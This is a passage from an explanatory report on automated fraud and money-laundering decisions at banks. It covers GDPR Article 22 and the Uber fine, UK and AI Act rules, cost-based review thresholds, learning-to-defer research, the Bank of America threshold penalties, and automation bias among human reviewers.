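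Responsibility for the decision depends largely on the vendor's role. The GDPR distinguishes a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a processor, which handles the data on a controller's instructions. SCHUFA, which scored people for its own business, was a controller. A vendor that only runs a model on the bank's records is more likely to be a processor, which leaves the bank responsible for the decision. By contrast, a vendor looks much more like a controller if it pools records from many banks and sells its own assessment of each account, as its role is then closer to SCHUFA's.

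How the bank uses the score also matters. In the earlier example, analysts reviewed 1,000 alerts and released 894 of them, so a high score prompted a review but did not decide the outcome. If they had confirmed 980 of the 1,000, the bank would struggle to show that the score had not determined the result. No percentage marks the boundary, though. The judges relied on the German court's description of how strongly lenders used the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A high rate of agreement can also mean that the tool is good. To defend its process, a bank needs records of what the analysts looked at and why they agreed. It should also have a contract that requires the vendor to explain a score when a client asks.

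Authorities have since applied Article 22 to other credit scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Austria's data protection authority ruled automated credit indicators unlawful in September 2025, and two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual calculations. In August 2026 a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers' homes.

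### Uber's automatic suspensions

The Dutch data protection authority (AP) applied Article 22 to suspected fraud in August 2026. It fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers and for telling them too little about those decisions. Only one GDPR fine has been larger. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and covers events between 2018 and 2022, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

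Uber's software looked for signs that drivers were cheating. Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the software suspended some drivers who appeared to have taken needless detours to raise the fare, or to have accepted trips they did not mean to complete. The Dutch regulator, the AP, also found that drivers with persistently low customer ratings permanently lost their accounts. The French regulator, CNIL, which cooperated in the investigation, stresses in *Automated decisions* (2026) that no human intervened, and that a driver with a blocked account could not take rides or earn money.

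Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Sterling that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it never closed such an account permanently without human review, and that its policies let drivers dispute a suspension. It denies ever having automated permanent deactivation, which contradicts the AP's finding on low ratings. It also points out that only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out drivers suspended on suspicion of fraud, and the AP has not published their number.

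Uber has appealed. On 8 October 2026 the European Data Protection Board reported that the courts had not yet made a final decision and that Uber had stopped the practices at issue. The fine may well be reduced. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that courts had annulled, or companies were contesting, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then.

Article 22 makes no distinction between banks and ride-hailing platforms such as Uber. A client who cannot reach her salary is in much the same position as a driver who loses his income because he cannot reach his account. The finding on fraud concerned temporary suspensions, so a bank cannot assume that a freeze is harmless because it will end.

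Monique Verdier, the AP's deputy chair, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being." Read strictly, her statement would rule out "action, then review" wherever the action has serious consequences. A bank has a better case than Uber for letting a tool act first, because stolen money can be out of reach within seconds, while a platform can usually correct an inflated fare afterwards. However, this urgency excuses only the initial stop.

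Regulators also expect human review to be more than a formality. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making*, a lawyers' commentary, notes that under the reasoning of the Dutch data protection authority (AP), a human reviewer must be able to change the result. The AP's 2025 draft advice added that reviewers should use that power when a case warrants it.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a rewrite of Article 22. The new text would make clear that a firm may leave a decision to software even if a person could have made it. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text. The existing article applies to banks until the EU adopts a new one.

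### Britain's looser rule

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended it. Articles 22A to 22D replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when most of Britain's data protection reforms took effect, according to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, describes the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*.

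A British bank may therefore let a tool freeze an account without showing that a contract, a law or the client's consent permits the automation. Article 22C of the British text, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), still requires the bank to tell the client about the decision and let her comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result. In the terms used earlier, "action, with appeal" is generally lawful in Britain even for a serious step, whereas in the EU it needs an exception.

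Two restrictions remain. First, a tool may make significant decisions based on sensitive data only under narrow conditions, such as explicit consent. Second, Article 22B forbids significant automated decisions that rely on a "recognised legitimate interest", a listed purpose for which British law now lets a firm use personal data without weighing its own interests against the client's. Crime prevention is on the list, so this restriction is easy to overlook in fraud work. A bank that freezes accounts automatically needs another legal basis, such as its contract with the client or ordinary legitimate interests, which do require it to weigh those interests.

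In its March 2026 draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, the regulator, the ICO, gives an automatic freeze on a bank account over potential fraud as an example of what can be a significant decision. But if a business chooses in advance which payment cards to accept and the software applies that choice, the ICO does not count this as a decision by the system.

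A bank should not rely too heavily on the card example. Its managers also choose in advance to block payments that score 95 or more, but the system still evaluates the client's behaviour to produce the score. The ICO says that people who design or build a system do not count as taking part in its decisions.

Meaningful human involvement, in the draft, requires a reviewer who:

- considers the case before the decision takes effect on the client
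- has the authority and discretion to change the outcome
- has the training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
- takes into account the relevant data behind the decision

The reviewer has to do this for every decision. If a bank checks one hold in 500, the other 499 have no meaningful human involvement. Under the rule on timing, a freeze that an analyst reviews an hour after it began is still an automated decision, although the review is a safeguard. The ICO also wants firms to keep a record of how the person took part. Only tests of reviewers can show whether those who meet all these conditions catch the tool's mistakes.

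The same automatic step can be trivial for one client and serious for another. If a bank cannot reliably tell these clients apart, the ICO advises it to apply the safeguards to everyone. For short holds, this need not take much work. The bank would meet most of Article 22C's requirements by sending a message that gives the reason in general terms, asks the client to explain the payment, and offers a number that reaches someone with authority to release it.

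This guidance is probably still a draft. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and the regulator planned to publish the final text that summer. But on 13 November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising, still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The regulator became the Information Commission on 30 September, so the final version should appear under that name. A statutory code of practice, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected to take effect before 2027, according to Mondaq.

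### The AI Act's exception for fraud detection

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does not class fraud detection as high-risk. The Act's heaviest duties, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight, apply mainly to uses listed in its Annex III. Point 5(b) of that list covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud".

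The exception depends on what the bank uses the system for. If the bank also uses a fraud model's output in lending decisions, that use may be high-risk even though the fraud check is not. Other entries on the list can also apply to tools used in a fraud process. One covers emotion recognition from biometric data, which could include software that analyzes a client's voice for signs of fear while an analyst asks her about a transfer.

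Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses on the list from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date affects credit-scoring models but not tools that only detect fraud.

A fraud tool outside the AI Act's high-risk list must still comply with the rest of the law. The Act bans some practices, including predicting that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Examining suspicious transactions is different, but a vendor that claimed to identify future fraudsters by temperament would risk breaking this ban. A chatbot that questions clients about their payments must disclose that it is an AI system, unless that is obvious. Article 22 of the GDPR also still applies, so a tool outside the high-risk rules can make an unlawful decision.

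### Who decides to file a suspicious activity report

An American bank must generally file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions of at least $5,000 involve illegal activity. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the relevant facts, so reporting lacks the urgency that justifies an automatic hold.

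The bank must file suspicious activity reports, but the federal regulation does not require a particular human to make each decision. Supervisors nevertheless expect a human to decide. The manual for federal bank examiners calls the choice "an inherently subjective judgment" and describes a process in which staff pass their findings to a final decision-maker, either an individual or a committee. Examiners are supposed to assess whether that process works, not second-guess individual reports.

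The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 instructed the Treasury to establish streamlined processes, including automated ones, for "noncomplex categories of reports". Such a process might suit a series of similar card thefts, where the facts fit into a form, but not the warehouse worker's account. The bank has to explain in the report why his conduct is suspicious, and his payments fit an innocent explanation equally well. A language model can draft the explanation, but the bank remains responsible for any errors.

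British law gives the task more clearly to a person. Staff at a bank report their suspicions to a nominated officer, who must decide whether the information gives grounds for knowledge or suspicion of money laundering. The officer can commit a criminal offence by failing to pass a report on to the authorities when the law requires it. A bank can automate the work that leads up to the officer's decision, but it still needs a person to serve as the officer.

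### California's rules on automated decisions

Among US states, California has the rules closest to Article 22. Its privacy agency has adopted regulations on technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, and businesses that already use such technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions, including decisions to provide or deny a person a deposit account or the transmission of funds. Judging by that wording alone, they seem to cover an automatic freeze.

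The state's rules on automated decisions mostly do not apply to banks' fraud tools, because the state privacy law they rest on exempts personal information already covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the federal law on financial privacy. That includes most of what a bank knows about its retail clients. Because the exemption applies to the data rather than to the whole bank, the state law may still cover information about job applicants or visitors to the bank's website.

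The rules could matter more to companies outside the financial sector. A rental platform that automatically rejects applicants its software flags for possible identity fraud might be making a significant decision about housing. It would generally have to either let people opt out of the automated decision or let them appeal to a person with the authority to overturn it. It could withhold details that would help fraudsters get past its checks.

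### Why the bank may not explain itself

In the United States, a bank that has filed a suspicious activity report may not tell the people involved in the transaction or disclose anything that would reveal that the report exists. Britain makes "tipping off" a criminal offence, and EU law contains a similar ban. These rules exist because a money launderer who learned of a report could move the remaining funds and warn associates before the police acted.

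This secrecy limits a client's ability to contest a decision. The warehouse worker may receive a letter saying that the bank is closing his account "following a review" and have no idea which payments led to the closure. If he appeals, the person who hears his case may have read a report that he cannot see or correct. The bank therefore needs a reviewer who can read the confidential file and did not write it.

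The American ban keeps the report secret, but not every fact behind it. A bank can generally tell the worker that it has questions about five payments of $400 and ask him for the booking confirmation, as long as nothing it says reveals a report. British staff must be more careful, because a disclosure likely to prejudice an investigation can be an offence.

Staff who fear a penalty may find it safest to say nothing. But if a bank usually gives reasons and goes silent only after filing a report, an experienced criminal can learn that silence means a report. Using a standard set of reasons and questions, whether or not there is a report, keeps the report secret more effectively and gives an honest client something to answer.

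## Setting the score at which the tool acts or calls a person

The threshold determines which cases reach analysts, who can correct the tool only on the cases they see. Moving it from 80 to 85 changes how many fraudulent payments go through without review and how many people the bank must employ. Because people review so few payments, the manager who sets the threshold also decides, in effect, what happens to nearly every payment.

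### What one threshold does to a million payments

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a day and 1,000 of them are frauds. These numbers are invented, and the fraud rate is ten times the Irish one used earlier, as it might be if the bank counted only transfers to new payees. The tool flags 80% of the frauds and, by mistake, 0.5% of the genuine payments:

- frauds flagged = 80% of 1,000 = 800
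- genuine payments flagged = 0.5% of 999,000 = 4,995
- alerts = 800 + 4,995 = 5,795
- precision = 800 ÷ 5,795 = 13.8%

Fraud is more common here than in the earlier example, but about six in seven alerts still concern an honest client. At the Irish rate of 1 in 10,000, the same tool at the same threshold would raise about 5,080 alerts, of which 80 would be frauds, and its precision would fall to 1.6%. A supplier's precision figure from one bank is therefore a poor guide to the tool's precision at another.

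The remaining 994,205 payments (99.4%) go out unreviewed, and 200 of them are frauds. If the analysts recognise 90% of the frauds in their queue, they release another 80 by mistake. The bank therefore misses two and a half times as many frauds below the threshold as in the queue, and even perfect analysts would not catch those 200. Unless the bank also samples payments below the threshold, its staff may learn of these frauds only when a victim complains.

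### The staff that a threshold requires

At 12 minutes each, 5,795 alerts take 1,159 hours to review. About 145 reviewers could finish them in a day if each read files for eight hours. Reviewers need breaks, though, and at six hours of reading each, the bank would need about 193.

If the bank has only 60 reviewers, they can handle 2,400 alerts in an eight-hour day. The bank could cut the time for each alert to about five minutes, which leaves little time for a telephone call. It could let the other 3,395 alerts wait, but after five days the queue would hold seven days' work, and any two-hour hold on those payments would have run out long before then. Or it could raise the threshold until only 2,400 alerts come through each day. The reviewers could then keep up, but the additional frauds missed would not appear in any report on their performance.

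The fourth possibility is a better tool, and its error rate on genuine payments affects staffing far more than its recall does. If the tool wrongly flagged 0.25% of genuine payments instead of 0.5%, alerts would fall to about 3,300 and the bank would need about 82 reviewers. Raising recall from 80% to 90% with the error rate still at 0.5% would catch 100 more frauds and require only two or three more reviewers.

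None of this tells the manager where the threshold should be. For that he needs to put a price on each kind of mistake.

### When stopping a payment costs less than releasing it

Take a single payment and leave reviewers out for the moment. Let p be the chance that it is a fraud, L the loss if a fraud goes out, and C the cost of stopping a genuine payment. If the bank releases the payment, it can expect to lose p × L on average. If it stops the payment, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C, because stopping does harm only when the payment was genuine. So the bank should stop it when

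p × L > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as

p > C ÷ (L + C)

If a missed fraud loses £2,000 and a wrongful stop costs £30, the break-even chance of fraud is 30 ÷ 2,030, or about 1.5%. A bank that stops every payment above that chance will stop some that are almost certainly genuine, because a wrongful stop costs much less than a missed fraud. If a wrongful stop costs £500, the break-even chance rises to 20%.

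The £30 might stand for a transfer that arrives an hour late, and the £500 for a refusal that makes the client lose a booking or a tradesman. C should include the client's lost afternoon and the landlord's late fee as well as the bank's own costs. A bank that counts only its own costs will set C too low and stop too many payments. It may also set L too low if the client bears the loss. L is only the money that stopping the payment would save, so it is smaller when the bank can usually recover some of the money anyway.

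The threshold should vary with the amount of the payment because L does. If C is £30, a bank should stop a £50 payment only if the chance of fraud exceeds 37.5%, but it should stop a £9,000 transfer if the chance exceeds 0.33%. C may also rise with the amount, because delaying a large payment, such as a house deposit, can do the client the most harm.

The rule uses the chance of fraud, so the bank first has to convert the score into a probability. It can take past payments that scored, say, between 80 and 85 and work out what share were frauds. In the earlier example, 8% of transfers like the £9,000 one were frauds, so its score of 84 means p = 8%. The bank has to repeat this calculation as criminals change their methods, and payments it stopped without finding out whether they were frauds will distort the result.

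The arithmetic also treats each stop as separate, but a client whose bank has stopped four genuine payments this year minds the fifth stop more than the first. If the rule recommends stopping one payment in fifty, C will rise above £30.

### Adding a reviewer

Now suppose the bank can hold the payment and pass it to an analyst. Her review takes 12 minutes, which costs £6 at £30 an hour. She recognises 90% of frauds and wrongly stops 5% of genuine payments. The expected cost of a review is the cost of her time plus the expected costs of missing frauds and stopping genuine payments.

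£6 + (p × 10% × L) + ((1 − p) × 5% × C)

The bank should choose whichever of the three options costs least. With L = £2,000, the expected costs per payment are:

| Chance of fraud | Cost of a wrongful stop | Release | Stop | Review | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | £30 | £4.00 | £29.94 | £7.90 | Release |
| 5% | £30 | £100.00 | £28.50 | £17.43 | Review |
| 20% | £30 | £400.00 | £24.00 | £47.20 | Stop |
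| 0.2% | £500 | £4.00 | £499.00 | £31.35 | Release |
| 5% | £500 | £100.00 | £475.00 | £39.75 | Review |
| 20% | £500 | £400.00 | £400.00 | £66.00 | Review |

Review pays within a band. Below the band the payment is so likely to be genuine that the analyst's time is wasted, and above it fraud is so likely that her occasional mistaken release costs more than the honest clients she spares. To find the two ends, write r for the cost of a review, d for the share of frauds she catches and f for the share of genuine payments she wrongly stops. Setting the cost of review equal to the cost of release gives the lower end, and setting it equal to the cost of stopping gives the upper end:

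- lower end: p = (r + f × C) ÷ (d × L + f × C)
- upper end: p = ((1 − f) × C − r) ÷ ((1 − f) × C + (1 − d) × L)

With C = £30, the band runs from about 0.4% to 9.8%. With C = £500, it runs from about 1.7% to 69%.

In the million-payment example, whether human review saves money depends on C. If the bank blocked all 5,795 alerts, it would wrongly stop 4,995 payments, at a cost of about £150,000 when C is £30. Having analysts review every alert would cost about £202,000, including £160,000 lost to the 80 frauds they release, so the 145 reviewers would make the bank and its clients worse off. When C is £500, blocking every alert costs £2.5 million and review costs about £320,000, so the same 145 people save more than £2 million a day.

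These totals are based on handling all alerts the same way, but a bank can do better by splitting them. At C = £30, it should let the tool stop payments with alerts above 9.8% and assign its analysts to payments below that, including some the tool did not flag.

### What moves the band

A larger loss lowers the band. For the £9,000 transfer with C = £30, review is worthwhile only between about 0.1% and 2.4%, so at p = 8% the tool should stop the payment itself. With C = £500, the band is about 0.4% to 34%, so the transfer falls inside it. That fits the arrangement suggested earlier, in which the tool imposes a two-hour hold and a person decides whether to refuse the payment.

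For small amounts, there may be no range of scores at which calling a person is worthwhile. If declining a genuine £40 card purchase costs the customer £5 in annoyance, a £6 review always costs more than declining the purchase. The tool should decide alone, and decline when the chance of fraud exceeds 11%.

Less accurate reviewers narrow the band from both sides. If an analyst misses a quarter of frauds, as in the earlier example of mistaken releases, and C is £30, her review is worth its £6 cost only when the probability of fraud is between 0.5% and 4.3%. The upper end moves most because mistaken releases are most probable when fraud is likely. The bank therefore needs to know how accurate its own analysts are before it sets the thresholds.

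If each genuine client whose payment goes to review also loses £5 because of the delay, the first band shrinks to between about 0.7% and 7.8%.

When a bank is short of analysts, a review can cost more than £6, because an analyst who reviews one alert leaves another unread. The full cost is her wage for the review plus whatever she would have saved on the next case. If that saving is £50, no review is worthwhile at C = £30, but at C = £500 the review band still runs from about 4.4% to 62%. Scarce analysts are therefore better used on decisions where a wrongful stop is expensive.

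They should also start with payments near the break-even point, where release and stop cost the same, rather than with the highest scores, because review saves most there. With C = £500, review saves £334 at 20% in the table. Reviewing a payment that is 90% likely to be a fraud costs £188.50, while stopping it without review costs £50. The law or the client's right to be heard may still require a person to review a high-scoring case, particularly before a closure, but the bank is then paying for review for a reason other than accuracy.

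### Reviewing every alert can reduce detection

*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, September 2026) makes a similar calculation for security teams that monitor company networks. Its model has three layers of detection software, and 2% of events are attacks. The analysts are as accurate as the reviewer above, recognising 90% of attacks and wrongly acting on 5% of harmless events. The software acts by itself on any alert that no analyst has read.

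When analysts review 12% of the alerts, the system acts on 97.1% of attacks and 12.6% of harmless events. When they review every alert, false alarms fall to 0.7%, but detection also falls, to 88.5%. Review can only lower detection, because the software catches 98.4% of attacks before anyone reviews its alerts, and an analyst who recognises nine in ten attacks will dismiss some of those it caught.

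Whether full review is worthwhile depends on the cost of missed attacks, false alarms and analysts' wages. In 1,000 events with 20 attacks, going from 12% to full review avoids about 117 false alarms but misses 1.7 more attacks, or roughly 68 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. If a miss costs £2,000 and a false alarm £30, one miss costs as much as about 67 false alarms, so the savings and losses almost cancel and the analysts' wages make full review more expensive overall. If a false alarm costs £500 instead, full review is clearly worthwhile.

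The paper concludes that a middle amount of review is best, but its equations do not support that when alerts are chosen for review at random. Each additional review lowers detection by a fixed amount and false alarms by a fixed amount, so if the first review is worthwhile, so is the last. A middle amount makes sense only if the bank picks the right alerts to review, as it does by using the band.

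Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers are also illustrative. They assumed the analysts' accuracy instead of measuring it, and kept it the same however long the queue got. They point out that automatic responses can fail too. If the software's blocks do not always work, human review is at less of a disadvantage.

### Learning which cases to give to which analyst

So far we have assumed that every analyst is equally good at every case. In a real team, one analyst may be quick to spot a false invoice but too trusting with investment scams. "Learning to defer" methods use past decisions to learn which cases the tool should keep, which it should pass on, and to whom.

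The online merchants described earlier use a simpler method and send analysts the cases where their model is least certain. This doesn't help when a case is hard for both the model and the analyst. A system that learns to defer estimates how likely the model and each analyst are to be right about a case, then gives it to whichever is most likely to be right.

Advisers have limited time, so the system has to plan for the team as a whole rather than send each case to whoever would judge it best. Suppose Anna would judge a doubtful investment transfer correctly 95% of the time and a false invoice 90% of the time, while Ben would be right 60% and 85% of the time. Anna is better at both, but each has time for only one case. If the invoice arrives first and goes to Anna, Ben gets the investment transfer, and the bank can expect 1.5 correct decisions out of two. If Ben takes the invoice and Anna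 waits for the investment transfer, the bank can expect 1.8.

Researchers at the University of Lisbon and Feedzai, a company that makes fraud-detection software, built *FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023), a test bed for such systems. They started from a public set of one million artificial applications to open a bank account, modelled on anonymised real ones, and added the decisions of 50 simulated analysts. Some analysts relied heavily on the model's score, some looked at only a few facts, and some were more likely to wrongly reject older applicants. The researchers also limited how many cases each analyst could take in a batch and made some analysts absent.

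In the simulated workflow, a model flags the highest-scoring applications for analysts to decide, and the bank accepts the rest automatically. The researchers set the threshold so that the model wrongly flagged 5% of genuine applicants, and it then caught 57.9% of the fraudulent ones. The threshold was 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. A sensible threshold can be this low when fraud is rare. Because the bank accepts every application below the threshold, the other 42% of fraudulent applicants would get an account however the system assigned the alerts.

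FiFAR provides 300 test scenarios for other researchers and uses them to compare two versions of its own deferral method with the simpler method based on the model's uncertainty. It measures fairness as well as accuracy, because models trained on these data tend to raise more false alerts about applicants aged 50 and over. A single threshold can therefore be correct on average even if most of the wrongful refusals fall on one group.

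A year later the group published a fuller method, DeCCaF, in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024). One model estimates the chance of fraud, and a second estimates how likely each analyst is to decide a given case correctly. A planning program then assigns all the cases at once to minimize the total cost of errors without exceeding anyone's workload.

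DeCCaF is more practical than earlier designs for two reasons. It can learn from records in which only one analyst decided each case, the kind most banks have. Its fraud model also learns to judge every case, including those that usually go to people. Some rival methods let the model specialise in the cases it keeps, so it would perform worst on the cases it had to take over when analysts were off sick.

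In tests with teams of nine simulated analysts, DeCCaF changed who reviewed which cases and reduced the cost of errors by 8.4% on average. But the figure depends on how the researchers simulated the analysts. A formula gave each one a chance of error that varied with the facts of the case, so the system had a stable pattern to learn. Real analysts tire, improve with experience and phone the client. The simulation also supplied the right answer for every case, whereas a bank seldom learns whether an applicant it rejected was fraudulent. The tests are evidence that the method can exploit predictable differences between analysts, but they don't show how predictable real analysts are.

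The researchers had good reason to simulate, because they found only two public datasets with real decisions by whole teams of people, covering 4,374 chest X-rays and 1,471 tweets. A bank has better material in its own files. It could give all its analysts the same few hundred old alerts with known outcomes, then repeat the exercise some months later. If the same people are still strong on the same kinds of case, a system of this sort can learn from that pattern. If not, the bank may as well assign the alerts at random.

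### Bank of America's 20-point threshold

Bank of America, the second-largest bank in the United States, kept a badly chosen threshold in its money-laundering controls for years. Crowley and Priamursky (2026), in *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, describe automated systems that followed fixed rules and say it is unclear whether the bank used AI. AI tools for payment fraud raise the same problem of where to set the threshold.

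The bank's monitoring system, Event Processor, gave points to alerts and added them up for each customer or group of linked activity. It opened a case for an investigator only when a total reached 20 points within 13 months. According to Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a law firm's account of the penalties, bank staff originally chose that threshold by judgement, and it stayed in place until December 2023. Some serious warning signs earned a single point, so a customer who triggered only those would have needed 20 of them before the system opened a case.

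In its own tests, the bank found that between 38% and 45% of the groups scoring just below 20 warranted a suspicious activity report. Just below the threshold is the right place to test it, because the yield there shows what the bank would gain by lowering it. The average precision of all alerts can be high even when many cases below the threshold deserve a report. A yield of two in five is about three times the precision in the million-payment example, where review could still save millions.

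Management instead reduced the weights overall in a 2021 revision, which the bank presented as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of reports. In 2023 the head of financial crimes had a senior manager repeat a test that had produced unwelcome results, and the conclusion the second time was that the system was working as intended. Crowley and Priamursky report that from 2019 to 2023 between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the system captured was never investigated.

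When the bank finally lowered the threshold, it reviewed what it had missed and found nearly 8,900 reports it should have filed, covering almost $4 billion. It expected investigations to double and thought it would need about 750 more people. UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations* (2026) gives the expected increase as about 16,000 investigations a month. If all 750 were investigators, each would handle about 21 a month, or one per working day. Each investigation takes much longer than a 12-minute fraud alert, which helps explain why a bank might be tempted to limit the number.

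The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, intervened on 23 December 2024 (OCC, 2024). Its *Consent Order* (2024) found that the bank had systemically failed to set appropriate thresholds for opening investigations and had too few resources to carry them out. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. Crowley and Priamursky put the backlog in 2024 at 200,000 alerts with no investigator assigned, so lowering the threshold had partly shifted the problem from undetected activity to unread alerts.

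The penalties followed on 13 October 2026. FinCEN, which collects the suspicious activity reports, imposed $1.2 billion, and the bank admitted that it had wilfully broken the law between January 2018 and July 2025. The OCC imposed $750 million, its largest penalty to date. FinCEN counted the OCC's penalty towards its own, so IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties* (2026) warns against adding the two. A separate $11.6 million sanctions settlement brings the total to the "more than $1.21 billion" that the U.S. Treasury announced.

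In its reply, quoted in KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026), Bank of America accepts responsibility for getting compliance right. It says it has invested billions of dollars in technology, assigned thousands of employees to the work and made good progress on the repairs. But the OCC found that more than a year after its 2024 order, the bank was still failing to pass some alerts to investigators.

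The cost rule helps explain why this went on for so long. The bank paid each investigator's salary, but a missed report harmed the police and the victims of crimes the bank never heard about. For the bank, L was therefore close to zero until the regulators came. FinCEN found that the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. At an assumed $100,000 a year each, 750 people would have cost $75 million a year, so the penalty equals about 16 years of their pay.

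A bank that refunds its clients may decide that some small payment frauds are not worth £6 of an analyst's time, but it may not skip a suspicious activity report to save an investigator's day, because the law requires the report. Still, no bank can investigate everything, so it needs some threshold. The law firm advises basing the threshold on risk rather than staffing, and deciding in advance how many misses are tolerable. Bank of America lacked an objective limit of that kind for most of the period.

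A lower threshold also harms some customers. If 38% to 45% of the groups just below the line deserved a report, the majority did not, and an investigator would have examined those customers' affairs needlessly. Even a report is not proof of a crime. The OCC had fined the same bank $125 million in 2022 over prepaid cards for unemployment benefits, and part of the problem was that the bank had frozen the accounts of genuine claimants (OCC, 2022).

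The 2024 order sets requirements for the bank, most of which would also suit a fraud team. The bank must document how it chooses and changes its thresholds, test them regularly against its actual customers and products, and have someone independent check them. The board must receive a written account of any failure that kept suspicious activity from review. Staff must record the key facts behind each decision not to file a report. The OCC also requires manual checks of anything the automated system does not cover.

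That last requirement matters because points don't help with activity the system barely scores. Two customers that ran online car auctions received more than 680,000 money orders between October 2020 and May 2025. Many were just under $3,000, the amount at which a bank must identify the buyer, and Event Processor had only limited coverage of such deposits. According to Legal 500, compliance staff noticed one of these customers and in 2022 recommended closing its accounts. The team managing the relationship objected that it was a large and valued client, and the accounts stayed open under a plan to reduce the risk.

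Crowley and Priamursky describe a feature that automatically released a payment if its alert matched one that an analyst had earlier cleared as a false positive, so one analyst's decision could also settle cases that no analyst had seen. This saved time when the first decision was right, but a mistaken clearance became a permanent rule, without a written reason that anyone could check. A bank that wants this feature should make each clearance expire and have a second person approve it before the tool may reuse it.

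### Merrill Lynch used the same score

Merrill Lynch, Bank of America's brokerage, also relied on Event Processor. In June 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined it $7.5 million for failing to file suspicious activity reports. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* reports that Merrill considered filing only for groups of events that scored 20 or higher. The firm's own analyses had shown since at least April 2020 that some groups below 20 would have led to reports if anyone had reviewed them, but Merrill kept the threshold for another three years and eight months. The activity at issue involved hundreds of millions of dollars.

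Like the parent bank's case, this one is about money-laundering controls and a scoring system that may not have used AI. It is a particular warning to brokers and advisory firms, many of which take their monitoring and its thresholds from a parent company or supplier. A score of 20 may mean something different for an investment account that moves money four times a year than for a current account with wages and card payments. Before relying on an inherited threshold, a firm should review a batch of its own clients' cases that scored just below it. Someone at the firm needs the authority to lower the threshold if too many of those cases turn out to be suspicious.

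## Making human review change wrong decisions

A well-chosen threshold sends the right cases to a reviewer, who then has to decide them better than the tool would have. The cost calculations above assumed that analysts recognise 90% of frauds and wrongly stop 5% of genuine payments. In a test on real online purchases, three professional fraud analysts recognised about half the frauds and wrongly declined 12% of the genuine orders. The test used hard cases that the merchant's model could not settle, which are the sort of case banks also send to people.

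### Why reviewers accept wrong recommendations

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake, according to the research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People follow wrong advice, as when an analyst refuses a genuine house deposit because the tool recommended refusing it. They also miss problems that the tool did not flag. For example, a clerk who sees no alert may not ask why a man who says he is the customer's nephew is answering for the customer.

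It is unclear how strong automation bias is among fraud analysts. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Many of the people who showed it were online workers doing tasks in which they had no stake, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own job. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the size of the bias also seems to vary with the screen design and with whether people have to answer for their decisions, both of which a bank can change.

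Alert fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from reading many alerts, nearly all of them false. At the 1.6% precision calculated earlier, an analyst who reads 40 alerts a day sees about two frauds every three days. If he released everything unread, he would be right more than 98% of the time. *CORTEX* (2025) cites the data breach at the American retailer Target, where alerts from the security software got lost among the others.

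Managers often respond to a long queue by setting a time target. According to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), the evidence on whether time pressure makes people rely more on a tool is mixed, and the effect may depend on the task. The more obvious harm in fraud work is that an analyst without time for a phone call has to decide from the records the tool has already scored.

Fear of blame pushes analysts towards stopping payments. If an analyst releases a fraudulent payment, the bank can trace the decision to him. If he refuses a genuine one, the client may pay another way, and nobody records a mistake. A practitioner interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of network security teams, similarly wanted language models to lean towards false positives, because staff can check and discard a false alarm. But in a bank, a false alarm means that a client's genuine payment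 has not gone through.

A written summary can mislead a careful reviewer even if every statement in it is true. Suppose a note on the warehouse worker lists five £400 payments from strangers and his quick transfers onward, but omits that the money went to a holiday letting agency. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns that such omissions can reverse the meaning of a source. It cites a study of AI-written clinical summaries in which omissions (3.45%) were more common than invented facts (1.47%). Fluent prose makes the problem worse because readers find it more credible, as *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out.

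### When reviewers dismiss correct alerts

Researchers call the opposite failure disuse. People who have seen many false alarms stop trusting the tool, even when it is right. An analyst who has released 30 flagged transfers to builders this week may release the 31st without asking who the builder is.

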